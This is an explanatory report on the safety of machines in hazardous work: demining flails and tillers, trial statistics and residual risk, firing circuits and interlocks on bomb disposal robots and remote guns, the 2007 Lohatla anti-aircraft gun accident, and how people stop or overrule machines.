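An excavator lifts the soil out so that people can search it elsewhere. The operator digs to a set depth, swings the bucket over a safe area and spreads the soil no more than 10 centimetres thick. Once the machine has moved away, deminers search the soil with rakes or metal detectors. A sifting bucket has a grid for a floor, and the operator shakes it until the loose soil falls through, leaving the larger objects.

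Machines can still miss mines that lie below the cut or fall off an overfilled bucket. The mesh also has to match the size of the mine. HALO Trust has fitted front-end loaders with a steel grill that catches anti-tank mines but lets soil and ordinary anti-personnel mines through. The grill protects the machine, but deminers still have to search what falls through.

HALO also feeds soil into adapted quarry crushers. When a metal detector senses a large object, the conveyor belt automatically stops and reverses before the object reaches the crushing chamber. A specialist then removes it.

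GICHD and the HMA Global SOPs both consider excavation reliable down to the depth dug. GICHD describes it as the only proven use of machines as the main clearance method, while the SOPs point out that people do the searching. HALO estimated that manual deminers in Afghanistan would have needed almost seven work cycles to destroy as many mines as its machines did in one. But over a wide area, lifting and sifting all the soil usually costs more than searching it by hand and can ruin the land. Excavation suits trenches, ditches and collapsed buildings, where searching by hand is most dangerous.

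### Checking depth and coverage

A tiller 3.48 metres wide cannot follow a small dip in the ground. If its drum is set to 20 centimetres and crosses a dip 10 centimetres deep, it treats only the top 10 centimetres of soil at the bottom and fills the dip with loose soil. The drum misses a mine 12 centimetres below the bottom of the dip, and the mine is then 22 centimetres below the new surface. According to GICHD, detectors may start to miss mines that contain very little metal at 13 centimetres.

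The machine loosens the soil and leaves the ground higher than before, which makes it hard to measure how deep the machine worked. HMA Global SOPs have the crew first run the machine over safe ground and measure how much the surface rises. Later, someone clears a path into the treated area by hand, digs down to firm soil and subtracts that rise from the depth of the hole. If the hole is 20 centimetres deep and the surface rose by 6, the machine worked to 14 centimetres. The crew measures at least five places and records the smallest result, because an average would hide the shallow spots.

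In South Sudan, the National Mine Action Authority's *National Technical Standards and Guidelines* (2025) require a similar test before a flail or tiller may work. Testers bury six chipboard panels on edge, five metres apart, across a strip of safe ground, and the machine drives over them. It must cut every panel to a depth of at least 13 centimetres across its full width. If one pass isn't enough, the machine repeats the run over the same panels, and it must then make as many passes in the field as it needed in the test.

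The rules also require lanes to overlap by 50 centimetres for medium and heavy machines, 30 for small ones and 20 for the lightest. For the 3.48-metre tiller, the overlap is 14 per cent of each lane. After an interruption, the operator must restart at least a metre behind the stopping point. These requirements are good checks on whether the tool reached the soil, but not on what happens to a mine there.

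### What the trials can prove

In 2002 the Swedish Explosive Ordnance Disposal and Demining Centre (SWEDEC) tested two flails, the Scanjack and the Hydrema 910, and a tiller, the Mine-Guzzler, on dummy mines with live igniters. Each machine had 900 mines to clear: 100 at the surface, 100 at a depth of 10 centimetres and 100 at 20 centimetres in each of three soils. The manufacturers chose the speed and working depth.

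The testers classed each mine as destroyed, separated from its igniter, damaged or unaffected. A mine could count as "destroyed" with almost half its explosive still in the soil. The Scanjack, which has two flails one behind the other, did best. The Mine-Guzzler set off significantly fewer mines than the other two machines, but on a separate plot with vegetation it detonated all ten mines and beat them both.

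Destroying ten mines out of ten in a trial is much weaker evidence of a machine's reliability than it sounds. If the machine misses a share p of mines, and each miss is independent of the others, its chance of destroying all n mines in a trial is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate consistent with a perfect score at 95 per cent confidence is the p that makes this chance 5 per cent. For ten mines, that rate is 26 per cent.

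| Mines in the trial, all destroyed | Highest miss rate that still fits, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 800 | 0.37% |
| 900 | 0.33% |

Destroying all 299 mines therefore supports only the claim that the machine misses fewer than 1 per cent. If one mine survived, that limit would rise to about 1.6 per cent. GICHD recommended at least 800 targets for each machine, and the table shows why a smaller trial cannot support a claim of near-perfect clearance.

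Even the limit for 900 mines applies only to mines, soils and depths like those in the trial. SWEDEC's targets imitated only two types of mine, so its results are weak evidence about a PMN-2. The analysis found no significant effect of depth or soil on detonation rates, but with only nine combinations per machine, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

CWA 15044, a 2004 European agreement on testing demining machines, sets out performance, survivability and acceptance tests, and South Sudan's rules use the same division. A performance test measures what the tool does. A survivability test checks whether the machine withstands an explosion, so a machine can pass it and still be poor at destroying mines. An acceptance test tries the machine in the conditions where it will work.

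Field records from Croatia cover more mines, but under less controlled conditions. In 2002, machines there encountered 2,004 mines. They detonated 63 per cent, damaged 33 per cent and left 73, just under 4 per cent, untouched, all in areas where the machines only cut vegetation. The records do not describe the condition of the 669 damaged mines. If even 1 per cent of them could still explode, six or seven live mines would have remained for the deminers. The figures also exclude any mine that both the machines and the deminers missed.

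### Why a second pass may not help

Suppose a flail destroys 90 of 100 mines. If each remaining mine has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed on each further pass, then on average one mine is left after the second pass and 0.1 after the third.

If five of the 100 mines have fuzes that resist every strike, the first pass destroyed 90 of the other 95, a success rate of 94.7 per cent. At the same rate, the second pass would leave an average of 0.3 ordinary mines and all five resistant ones.

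| Passes | Mines left if all are equally vulnerable | Mines left if five resist every strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

A crew cannot tell from the first pass which column applies, because it looks the same in both cases. HMA Global SOPs warn that a tool which fails to set off a mine once may well fail a dozen times. Extra passes don't change the fuze, but they can still bring the tool down to the required depth, as in the South Sudanese board test.

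Steel wheels may do better against some mines. The demining company Mechem drove armoured vehicles with steel wheels over minefields in Mozambique and set off 89 to 96 per cent of PMN-1 and PMN-2 mines, according to GICHD. The PMN-2 withstands a short hammer blow, but evidently not the weight of a heavy vehicle. The same wheels set off only 7 to 8 per cent of wooden PMD-6 mines, many of which had rotted, and about 2 per cent of POM-Z fragmentation mines. A machine's detonation rate is therefore nearly meaningless without the type of mine.

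### Can a machine clear land by itself?

Manufacturers often call their products clearance machines, but in humanitarian demining, clearance means removing or destroying every explosive item down to a specified depth. HMA Global SOPs state that no machine can do this reliably just by driving over the ground, and call any claim to the contrary a "deliberate lie". They advise planners to expect about half the performance a manufacturer promises.

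One of the preferred machines is the MV-4, a remotely controlled flail weighing 5.6 tonnes. Its manufacturer reports that it can dig to 24 centimetres and treat up to 2,000 square metres an hour. But the procedures limit its digging to 5 centimetres and recommend it mainly for cutting vegetation and loosening the surface. Manual deminers can then work faster and are less likely to have accidents caused by frustration with hard ground.

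GICHD was far more optimistic in 2004, arguing that demining organisations were underusing machines, which could sometimes be the main clearance method on suitable ground. In Bosnia, machines prepared 781,634 square metres for Norwegian People's Aid, and the people and dogs that followed found one apparently working mine, close to a large tree where the flail had probably never reached it. The Lebanese army trusted a flail to fully clear scattered minefields, but the United Nations-coordinated operation in the country's rocky south barred the use of flails for full clearance.

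These successes are evidence in the machines' favour, but they do not establish a miss rate. The Bosnian figure is an area, and the number of mines the flails destroyed there is unknown. Most suspected land contains no explosive items. Across 15 clearance programmes, such items occupied about 2 per cent of the area cleared, if each takes up one square metre. A machine can therefore cover a lot of land without missing a mine because there were none to miss. Several manufacturers also contributed to GICHD's case studies. HMA Global SOPs support the case against machines with photographs and experience, but they give no miss rates either.

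Both sources want machines to prepare ground and help locate minefields. They disagree mainly about land where a machine has set nothing off, which GICHD thought might need little or no further search. At the Croatian detonation rate of 63 per cent, three mines would all fail to detonate only about 5 per cent of the time, but at Mechem's 2 per cent rate for POM-Zs, ten mines would all fail to detonate 82 per cent of the time. A lack of detonations is therefore useful evidence only if surveyors already know which mines to expect, and on suspected land they often don't.

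The stricter view is the better rule for land that people will farm or build on. South Sudan adopted it in its November 2025 rules, which require deminers to search all machine-treated ground below the surface by hand. HMA Global SOPs also accept dogs for the search and sometimes allow deminers to search only part of an area where a machine has found nothing.

### Searching behind the machine

A flail can make the search both easier and harder. It leaves loose soil that is quick to dig and clears away vegetation and tripwires. But a metal-cased mine that explodes scatters thousands of splinters, each of which can set off a detector, and traces of explosive spread over the ground and confuse dogs. Dust may also hide a mine lying on the surface.

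Suppose a field holds 1,000 mines and a manual search misses 1 per cent of those within reach. The search alone would leave ten mines. If a flail first destroys all but 50, the search should leave 0.5 on average. But if the flail has buried 12 of those 50 beyond the detectors' range, about 12.4 remain, more than without the machine. The number of mines a machine destroys is therefore a poor measure of residual risk when the machine also buries some of the rest too deep to detect.

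Deminers need to know where the machine has been and what it set off. In South Sudan, an observer records each detonation and each mine that the machine visibly throws out. Anyone who finds a mine behind a flail, or part of one with its fuze, must destroy it where it lies, because even pulling it from a distance could set it off. Deminers searching by hand also miss mines, and GICHD cites a count in which missed mines caused around 18 per cent of accidents during manual demining.

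### What 70 per cent accuracy leaves out

HALO Trust's software for finding mines in drone photographs has a reported accuracy of about 70 per cent. Strictly, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions that a picture shows nothing dangerous. The table shows three very different programs that would all score 70 per cent on 1,000 pictures, of which 20 show a mine.

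| Program | Pictures with mines found | Pictures with mines missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 300 |
| B | 14 | 6 | 294 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 280 |

Program A would be a useful assistant, but program C would be worse than having no program. A program that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate. People also use "accuracy" loosely to mean the share of mines found or the share of alarms that are real. Either figure is more useful when given for each type of mine.

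An ordinary photograph shows only the surface, so even software that found every visible mine could not by itself establish that land is safe to release. If 30 of a field's 100 mines are visible and the software finds 70 per cent of those, it finds 21 and misses 79. Tests on photographs do not count mines hidden under soil or leaves as errors, so the software's score can rise without the field becoming any safer.

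The software is still useful for showing surveyors where to start. A mine in a photograph is good evidence of a minefield, and several in a row can show which way it runs. A person should check each alarm and decide where to send the deminers. A photograph without an alarm is much weaker evidence that the ground is clear, as is a flail pass without an explosion, so the land still needs a survey or search before anyone declares it safe.

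### Keeping people away from the machine

Remote control has already protected operators in accidents that could have killed them. An anti-tank mine severely damaged a 32-tonne, remotely controlled Mine Clearance Cultivator, but nobody was inside. The machine was working beside a wrecked T-55 tank, which had been pushing mine rollers when an earlier mine broke through its hull, with fatal results. According to HMA Global SOPs, both machines left all the smaller anti-personnel mines behind, so deminers still had to search the whole area.

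In another accident, a large flail with its operator on board drove over a mine that its hammers had not set off. The explosion damaged the cab, injured the operator and nearly wrecked the machine. A flail that breaks up the soil above a deep anti-tank mine can make its tracks more likely to set the mine off. The procedures therefore forbid deliberately using demining machines in areas known to contain anti-tank mines. Armour may reduce the operator's injuries, but a driver surrounded by dust and heavy plates often cannot see the tool and has to follow radio directions from outside, which leaves little reason to have anyone in the cab.

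The table compares minimum distances from a working machine in HMA Global SOPs and the rules of South Sudan's National Mine Action Authority.

| Person or place | Global SOPs, 2018 | South Sudan, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator behind a shield | 10 m | 50 m |
| Remote operator in a mine-protected vehicle | 10 m | 10 m, behind the machine |
| Operator in the open, anti-personnel mines | 25 m | 100 m for blast mines, 150 m for fragmentation mines |
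| Operator in the open, anti-tank mines | 50 m | 150 m |
| Other staff in protective equipment | 150 m | 100 m for blast mines, 200 m for fragmentation or anti-tank mines |
| People without protective equipment | 200 m | 200 m for blast mines, 300 m for fragmentation or anti-tank mines |
| Search dogs | 300 m | No separate figure |
| Inhabited buildings | 250 m, windows open | No separate figure |
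| Another working machine | 100 m | 100 m |

Where the Global SOPs set distances of 25 and 50 metres, they require both a shelter and protective equipment, so an operator may not stand in the open with only a vest and visor for protection.

Distance works mainly because fragments spread out. If a mine throws N fragments evenly over a half-sphere, the average number that hit a person with a frontal area A at distance R is:

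N × A / (2πR²)

If an explosion throws out 1,000 fragments and a person presents an area of half a square metre, the average number of hits is 0.13 at 25 metres and 0.008 at 100 metres. Quadrupling the distance therefore cuts the average to a sixteenth. This only roughly describes the gain, because real fragments spread unevenly and air slows them.

However, the operator is supposed to notice a broken chain and stop the machine, which is easier from closer up. At 100 metres, the chain looks a quarter of the size it does at 25. An armoured vehicle close behind the machine offers protection and a better view. Teams without one can use an observer, a camera or a drone to help with the view. HMA Global SOPs recommend watching from beside the machine's path, which also keeps the operator out of the way of anything it throws forwards.

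Flails need their safety distance even on ground without mines, because a broken chain or hammer can fly a long way with great force. The rule for the MV-4 therefore applies whenever the flail is turning, including during a test in a yard.

Distance protects operators and deminers while the machine works, but according to the accident record in HMA Global SOPs, the most dangerous moment comes afterwards, when they walk on the treated ground. Some have been severely injured because they assumed that the machine had set off every sensitive mine. The procedures forbid anyone to walk there until deminers have searched the ground or a supervisor has formally declared it free of any sign of explosives.

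The machine can also carry a mine out of the field. After each job the operator drives it to a marked inspection area, where a deminer in protective equipment checks the tool for trapped mines before a mechanic touches it. If the machine breaks down among the mines, other work within 150 metres stops. A mine-protected vehicle may be able to tow it out. Otherwise, deminers clear a path at least two metres wide to the machine and at least three metres of ground on every side of it before the mechanic goes in.

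## Firing circuits and mechanical limits on disposal robots and guns

A flail strikes whatever lies beneath it, whereas a bomb disposal robot works on a single object, with an operator choosing each movement of its arm. The robot often carries a disrupter or an explosive charge, so its crew has to keep both that and the bomb from going off unintentionally. A remotely operated gun adds another danger because it can turn towards people before it fires.

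### Inspection, handling and disruption

Remote inspection comes first and carries the least risk, because the robot touches nothing. The robot might then move a coat that blocks the view, open a bag or carry the object away from a building. Any of these could set off the device, so a careful operator has the robot touch as little as possible.

American military robots usually disrupted a device by using their arm to place plastic explosive on it, according to Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced*. Police in a railway station would generally prefer a disrupter, which should do less damage to the building.

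If the device explodes early, the robot takes the blast. Foster-Miller, the maker of the Talon, said in 2007 that military workshops in Iraq were repairing more than 400 bomb-damaged robots a week and returning them to work within four hours. In the same statement, it put counter-bomb missions in Iraq and Afghanistan at over 30,000 a year. At 400 robots a week, or 20,800 a year, explosions would have damaged a robot in about two out of three missions, which is hard to believe. The repair count may have included ordinary breakdowns, and the company was also selling the spare parts. But even a tenth of that number would mean 40 robots a week damaged in explosions that might otherwise have hit a technician.

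### When something goes wrong beside the bomb

An arm can jam because grit has got into a joint or because the gripper has caught on something. The operator may not be able to tell which, since most control units give no sense of touch. Pushing harder is dangerous because the arm on one version of the Talon can lift 65 pounds (29 kilograms), more than enough to crush a parcel. The motor controller should therefore cut the current automatically when the arm meets more resistance than the task should involve, and brakes should hold the joints where they are. The operator can then try to retrace the last movement. Driving the whole robot backwards is a poor alternative if the gripper may still be attached to the bomb.

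Some evidence suggests that people press too hard when they control a robot arm directly. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020) cites an earlier user study in which a robot pressed on a body to locate inclusions. Direct remote control was faster than the more automated methods but used the most force. That was a medical task, and a bomb technician is likely to be more cautious than a laboratory volunteer, but speed is still a poor measure of success when the object might explode.

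A frozen camera is worse than a dead one because the operator sees a normal picture of a scene that has since changed. The control unit should show how old the picture is and stop the arm when the picture is too old. If the first camera fails, a second one on a separate cable lets the operator at least back the arm away. If no picture remains, the arm should hold still, as it should after a loss of signal.

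If a bomb explodes while a robot is handling it, the wrecked robot may still carry a loaded disrupter with damaged wiring. The crew can't assume the disrupter has fired just because the control screen has stopped receiving data. Some of the bomb's explosive may also lie unexploded nearby. The crew should treat the disrupter and any remaining explosive as live and, if possible, send a second robot to look.

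### A separate circuit for firing

An operator who pushes the wrong lever while driving, the kind of slip common in Carlson's examples, can usually steer back, but cannot undo an accidental shot. The firing control should therefore not be a spare button on the joystick.

Designers can put two switches in series between the battery and the disrupter. The operator closes the first by arming and the second by firing, using controls that need different movements, such as turning a key and then lifting a cover to press a button. Springs hold both switches open, and each needs power to stay closed. If the power fails, the computer shuts down or a control wire breaks, the springs open the circuit and the disrupter does not fire. While the system is disarmed, another contact connects the disrupter's two firing wires so that stray current mostly bypasses the igniter.

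Two switches are much safer than one, provided that they fail independently. If each has one chance in 10,000 of sticking closed during a task, both will stick in one task in 100 million. But if a tenth of those faults affect both switches at once, for example because water gets into a shared connector, the chance rises a thousandfold, to about one in 100,000. Separate cables and different types of switch therefore improve safety more than a third identical switch on the same cable.

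A switch stuck closed can also go unnoticed for months, because the robot still behaves normally. Only the other switch then prevents firing. Before each arming, the circuit should check that both switches are open and block arming if either is closed.

Two switches make the disrupter more likely to fail when the operator wants it to fire. If each has a 1 per cent chance of failing to close, the pair will fail about 2 per cent of the time. This is better than an unintended firing, but the crew must wait before anyone approaches because they cannot tell from a distance why the disrupter did not fire.

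Another reason to keep the firing circuit apart from the driving computer is that manufacturers often update the software for cameras, maps and motors, and these updates should not be able to close a firing switch. A separate circuit can also stay small enough for engineers to test every likely fault, which they could never do for all the software on a modern robot. They can cut each wire and remove each power supply in turn to check that the disrupter stays safe.

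Interlocks prevent firing in situations where it is never right. One can block arming while the robot is driving or the disrupter is in its travelling position. Another uses a key that the technician removes from the control unit and carries to the robot, so that nobody else can arm the disrupter while the technician is working there. The disrupter should also disarm automatically after a short time and whenever the robot loses its control signal. The operator still has to decide whether firing is wise.

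### How much of the handling is automatic

On robots in service, the main automated part of handling is coordinating the arm's joints. An operator who moves each joint separately needs several movements to push the gripper straight forward, which may be why direct remote control has limited robots such as the PackBot to arms with few joints. With coordinated control, the operator steers the gripper and the computer works out each joint's angle. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology encourages this method in its dexterity tests (*Standard Test Methods for Response Robots*, 2022).

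Research systems automate much more. *Autonomous Grasping On Quadruped Robot With Task Level Interaction* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that walks to a chosen place, finds an object, grasps it and puts it down elsewhere. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) tests control software on 12 pick-and-place tasks with four types of robot. *Recova* (2026) adds automatic recovery from failures to a robot that stacks rings, packs a pencil box and handles mahjong tiles. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), the control program π0.5 can call a second model, Astra, for help during simulated household tasks.

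| System | Handling steps without a person steering | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, 2025 | Finding, grasping and placing an object | 75% of 12 grasps |
| Qwen-RobotManip, 2026 | Picking up and placing, with retries | 63.3% on average over 12 tasks |
| Recova, recovery off | Stacking, packing and drawing tiles | 77.5% on average |
| Recova, recovery on | The same, with automatic recovery | 87.5% on average |
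| π0.5 alone, 2026 | Simulated household tasks | 95.5% of 200 attempts |
| π0.5 with Astra, 2026 | The same | 97.5% of 200 attempts |

The rows measure different tasks, so they cannot be ranked against each other, and several of the figures are uncertain. Nine successful grasps out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate from about 43 to 95 per cent. Astra's help changed the result by four attempts in 200, which could easily be chance. *Recova* reports a larger gain of ten percentage points, and recovery produced the best result on every task.

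None of these objects could explode, though, and that matters most for the automatic retries. When a grasp slips, Qwen-RobotManip's software tries again, which is sensible with a paper cup. A bomb that slips out of the gripper may have turned over or come open, so the operator's earlier assessment may no longer hold. A disposal robot should stop after a slip and let the operator look before it tries again. Much of the improvement in success rates would then disappear, because it comes from second attempts.

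Success rates also fall quickly when a job has several steps. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot that entered a mock building, searched rooms and moved a recycling bin away from a door. The demonstration combined seven main behaviours. If each had worked 90 per cent of the time, which they did not, the whole sequence would have succeeded with probability:

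0.9^7 = 0.48, or 48 per cent

Each behaviour would need a success rate of 98.5 per cent for the whole sequence to succeed nine times out of ten. The robot completed the demonstration in under eight minutes, but the researchers suspect that this was because they had carefully set up and tested the starting conditions, which bomb technicians cannot do.

Shared control is a more realistic step for disposal robots. The operator steers the arm while software keeps it clear of obstacles or draws it gently towards the target. *From Perception to Assistance* (2026) tested this on Boston Dynamics' Spot against unaided remote control and automatic execution triggered by the operator. Any contact with the surrounding structure counted as a failure, a standard much closer to bomb disposal than the usual one. However, the main operator completed only five trials of each task in each condition, and even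 five successes out of five would be compatible with a true failure rate of 45 per cent.

The closest recent case from a real emergency involved a chemical plant fire rather than a bomb. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the fire, a ground robot with a custom-made tool opened a critical valve, ending the danger of a large gas explosion. The result is impressive, but a single success is not enough to estimate a success rate. The paper lists poor communications and the need for better operator assistance among the limitations of using research robots in emergencies.

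Research published in 2025 and 2026 does not seem to include a success rate for automated handling of suspected bombs. In an older feasibility study, *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019), a humanoid robot completed tasks relevant to handling improvised explosive devices (IEDs). Falls remained a significant problem, according to the study, because even infrequent ones can ruin a mission. On the current evidence, software can reasonably help move the robot's arm, but a person should still choose each contact with the device.

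### What the standard tests measure

Bomb squads used to have little besides salespeople's demonstrations to judge robots by. Phil Mattson, who chairs the committee responsible for robot tests at ASTM International, a standards organisation, recalls responders arriving at emergencies with robots whose abilities they did not know, according to Service to America Medals' *Adam Jacoff*. NIST made tests for bomb disposal robots an early priority, and ASTM publishes the finished methods.

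NIST has led work on more than 50 test methods for ground, water and small flying robots. Its 2022 list has 39 for ground robots, covering areas such as radio range, sharpness of vision and dexterity, along with a draft test for delay in video and control. In one type of dexterity test, the robot has to remove a stowed object, carry it and place it. Others require the robot to work with its arm at various reaches. Diagonal rails on the floor can tilt the robot, so the operator has to compensate with the arm. ASTM International's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Capabilities* (2025) covers dexterity in inspection and applies to remotely operated robots in complex and often hazardous places.

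The apparatus is easy to copy, so a squad can compare two robots on the same task without relying on either manufacturer. It can also test several operators on one robot to see who needs more practice. When ASTM expanded its collection of response robot test methods in 2016, the stated aims included measuring the reliability of assistive and autonomous behaviours, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *ASTM Increasing Response Robot Test Methods* (2016).

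If a robot completes a test task 30 times without a failure, for example, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A squad would have to run the robot for months to measure its mean time between failures. Operators in a test also know that nothing will explode, so they may work faster and more calmly than they would beside a bomb.

A robot's dexterity score does not measure the safety of its firing circuit. A robot that places every object perfectly could still have a disrupter that fires when water gets into a plug. NIST includes safety among its subjects, but a buyer should ask specifically for the results of fault tests on the firing circuit.

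### Power, firing sectors and stops on a gun

A remotely operated gun needs the same separation, but it also has motors that turn and raise the barrel. The operator has to turn the gun to look around with its sights, so the turning motors are often on when nobody intends to shoot. Their power supply should therefore be separate from the firing supply.

Power isolation means physically disconnecting both supplies so that neither the operator nor the computer can restore them. An armourer who comes to clear a jam opens a switch at the gun, locks it open and keeps the key. This prevents the gun from turning or firing under power but does not unload it. A round may remain in the chamber, and springs or hydraulic pressure may still move parts of the mount. The armourer also needs a mechanical lock on the barrel and should stay out of the line of fire.

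A permitted firing sector is the range of directions in which the gun may shoot. Software compares the barrel's angle with the sector's limits many times a second and blocks firing outside them. The crew can give the sector a complicated shape, for instance with a gap around a village. But if the sensor that measures the angle slips by 30 degrees, the permitted sector shifts by 30 degrees on the ground, and the software will not detect the error.

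An end-stop is a solid block on the mount that prevents the barrel from turning any further, whatever the software commands, so it does not have this weakness. A heavy barrel arriving at full speed could damage the stop, so a switch ahead of the block cuts power to the motor and the firing circuit. At 60 degrees a second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds before the power is off (both assumed figures), the barrel turns 6 degrees before it starts to slow down. The switch must be far enough from the block to allow for those 6 degrees and the braking distance.

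End-stops suit a fixed gun on a perimeter because it does not need to point back into the base. An anti-aircraft gun has to turn full circle to follow aircraft, so its stops must be removable, and a crew can forget to fit them. Even a correctly fitted stop does not protect a patrol returning through the permitted sector. The patrol's safety depends on who gives permission to fire and what they know.

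There is little public evidence on how often armed robots move without a command. Defense Industry Daily reports that in 2008 the maker of SWORDS, an armed version of the Talon, said three of them had been in Iraq for almost a year with no uncommanded movements. The company acknowledged several minor movement problems during earlier development. Three robots could go a year without an incident even if the average rate were one per robot per year, so the manufacturer's record shows only that such movements were not very frequent.

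### The Lohatla accident

The clearest example of why these barriers matter involved a gun with a crew of four. On 12 October 2007, soldiers of South Africa's 101 Battery were practising with eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns at the army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, facing north towards ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. It was the battery's first day of using live ammunition in the exercise.

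The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told the South African National Assembly (2007) what happened. Soon after firing began, the gun at the right-hand end of the line had a stoppage. Technicians repaired it while the other guns went on firing, which he called normal drill. When its crew fired again, the gun swung completely to the left, along the line, and one barrel fired a burst. The shells hit the next gun first and then killed or injured people at all the guns beyond it. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

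The anti-aircraft gun had computerised controls, but it was not an autonomous sentry. It was not being used to find or choose targets that morning, and the crew had set it to manual, the mode in which they aimed the gun and clamped the barrel in position. In electric mode the barrel could move, and a computer kept it within boundaries set in advance. Some news outlets still treated the deaths as a robot killing people. Democracy Now!'s *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007) called the weapon a "robotic anti-aircraft cannon".

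#### How long the burst lasted

Early accounts greatly overstated how many shells the gun fired. The Mail & Guardian, relaying another newspaper, reported that it had fired hundreds of shells and emptied its magazine while an officer tried to stop it. Lekota told the Assembly that it had fired 15 to 20 shells in one-eighth of a second. His written statement, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), gives the same number but gives the time only as "under a second". After the inquiry, *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported eight shells in two seconds.

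The difference matters to an operator trying to stop such a gun by hand. Eight shells in two seconds, at an even rate, is four a second. If the operator needed 1.5 seconds to notice the movement and press a stop control that works instantly, six shells would already have left the barrel.

| Reported burst | Fired within 1.5 seconds | Prevented by the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 8 shells in 2 seconds | 6 | 2 |
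| 15 to 20 shells in one-eighth of a second | All | None |

The minister's figures of 15 to 20 shells and one-eighth of a second cannot both be right. Each barrel of this type of gun fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, so it could fire only one or two shells in that time. At the normal rate, 15 to 20 shells would take about 1.6 to 2.2 seconds, which is close to the duration in the later report. About 14 shells would then have been fired before the operator reacted, and stopping the gun could have prevented only the last one to six. Whichever figures are right, a person with a stop button would have been too late for most of the shells.

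#### The broken link

Software was suspected early on. Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air defence guns in the 1990s, told ITWeb that he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. The crew had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop it from swinging, but it knocked the poles down. But an expert at the defence publisher Jane's told New Scientist that this was "not a robot gone out of control" (Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007)). He suspected that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition and made the gun spin.

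Engelbrecht reports that in January 2008 the military board of inquiry and the police both blamed a mechanical failure and ruled out software and human negligence. The board found that the link between a selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, had broken on gun 124. The lever's full name, the "hand motor actuator selector lever", suggests that it switched between turning the gun by hand and by motor. If so, a break could leave the lever in the manual position while the gearbox was still connected to the motor. This inference does not explain why the clamp, which should have held the barrel, did not do so. The published findings do not establish whether the crew had reapplied the clamp after the repair or whether it gave way.

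The army then found more sheared pins. Ten of its 48 guns of this type had them, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. The board's technical committee also learned that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a similar pin failure in another country. Army Technology later called the problem a design flaw. The board recommended inspecting and maintaining the guns before any more training, redesigning them for safer handling, and testing them again before the army accepted them back.

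The broken pin can hardly be the whole explanation, because ten of the 48 guns had one. If those pins had been broken for some time, a random line of eight guns would have had an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. Two days before the accident, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble. A gun with a broken pin could evidently work normally on most days, so something else probably had to go wrong before it swung round, perhaps during the repair. However, the other pins may have broken only shortly before the inspection, which would weaken this argument.

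A record of successful firing is a poor test of a safety part. Firing thousands of rounds revealed nothing about the pins, but an inspection found ten broken ones. Successful firing would not reveal a stuck switch in a disrupter's firing circuit either.

#### The missing end-stops

Young was wrong to suspect the software, according to the inquiry, but his objection about end-stops still stands. He said after the findings that end-stops would have kept the gun from swinging and would also have disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. The information he had suggested they were not in place, and he was sure somebody had been negligent.

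The two explanations are compatible, since the broken link would explain why the gun turned and the missing end-stops would explain why nothing stopped it. The inquiry's finding of no negligence is convincing only if it covers both. Lekota's statements weakly support Young, because they describe the clamp and the computerised boundaries as the safeguards and do not mention end-stops. An opposition politician, Pieter Groenewald, said that the gun also had static safety pins to limit its firing area, and asked why they had not helped (Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*).

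Anyone with the full report could answer Groenewald. But before the findings came out, the ministry said it was unlikely to release all of it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). The report was still secret when Groenewald asked again under a later minister.

The exercise would have allowed narrow limits on how far each gun could turn. With stops 10 degrees either side of north, each gun could still have covered a strip more than 500 metres wide at the nearest targets. The next gun in the line stood 90 degrees to the left, so a stop strong enough to hold would have halted the barrel 80 degrees short of it, whatever had broken in the gearbox.

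## How a person stops or overrules the machine

An end-stop halts a gun barrel even if nobody is paying attention. Most other ways of stopping a robot depend on a person noticing trouble, deciding to act and reaching the right control in time. The machine must then stop without causing a different accident.

### Five ways to intervene

A pause is a temporary halt, as when a guard stops a patrol robot while a school class walks past and wants it to carry on afterwards. An emergency stop is for danger, so the machine stays stopped until somebody deliberately resets it. In a manual takeover, the operator starts steering a machine that had been steering itself. The table lists these three alongside prior authorisation and veto.

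| Control | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halts the task for a while | The machine carries on |
| Emergency stop | Ends hazardous motion or action until a reset | The machine carries on |
| Manual takeover | Starts steering | The machine keeps steering itself |
| Prior authorisation | Approves an action | The machine does not act |
| Veto | Cancels an action in time | The machine acts |

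Confusing pause, takeover and emergency stop can injure someone. A mechanic who reaches into a paused flail is relying on software not to restart it. Takeover is a poor substitute for an emergency stop because the operator has to understand the scene before steering. A robot should therefore halt when the operator asks for control, and move again only after the control stick has returned to its centre.

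### Stop categories and the red button

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of industrial robot arms, summarises them:

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then power goes off |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control, and power stays on |

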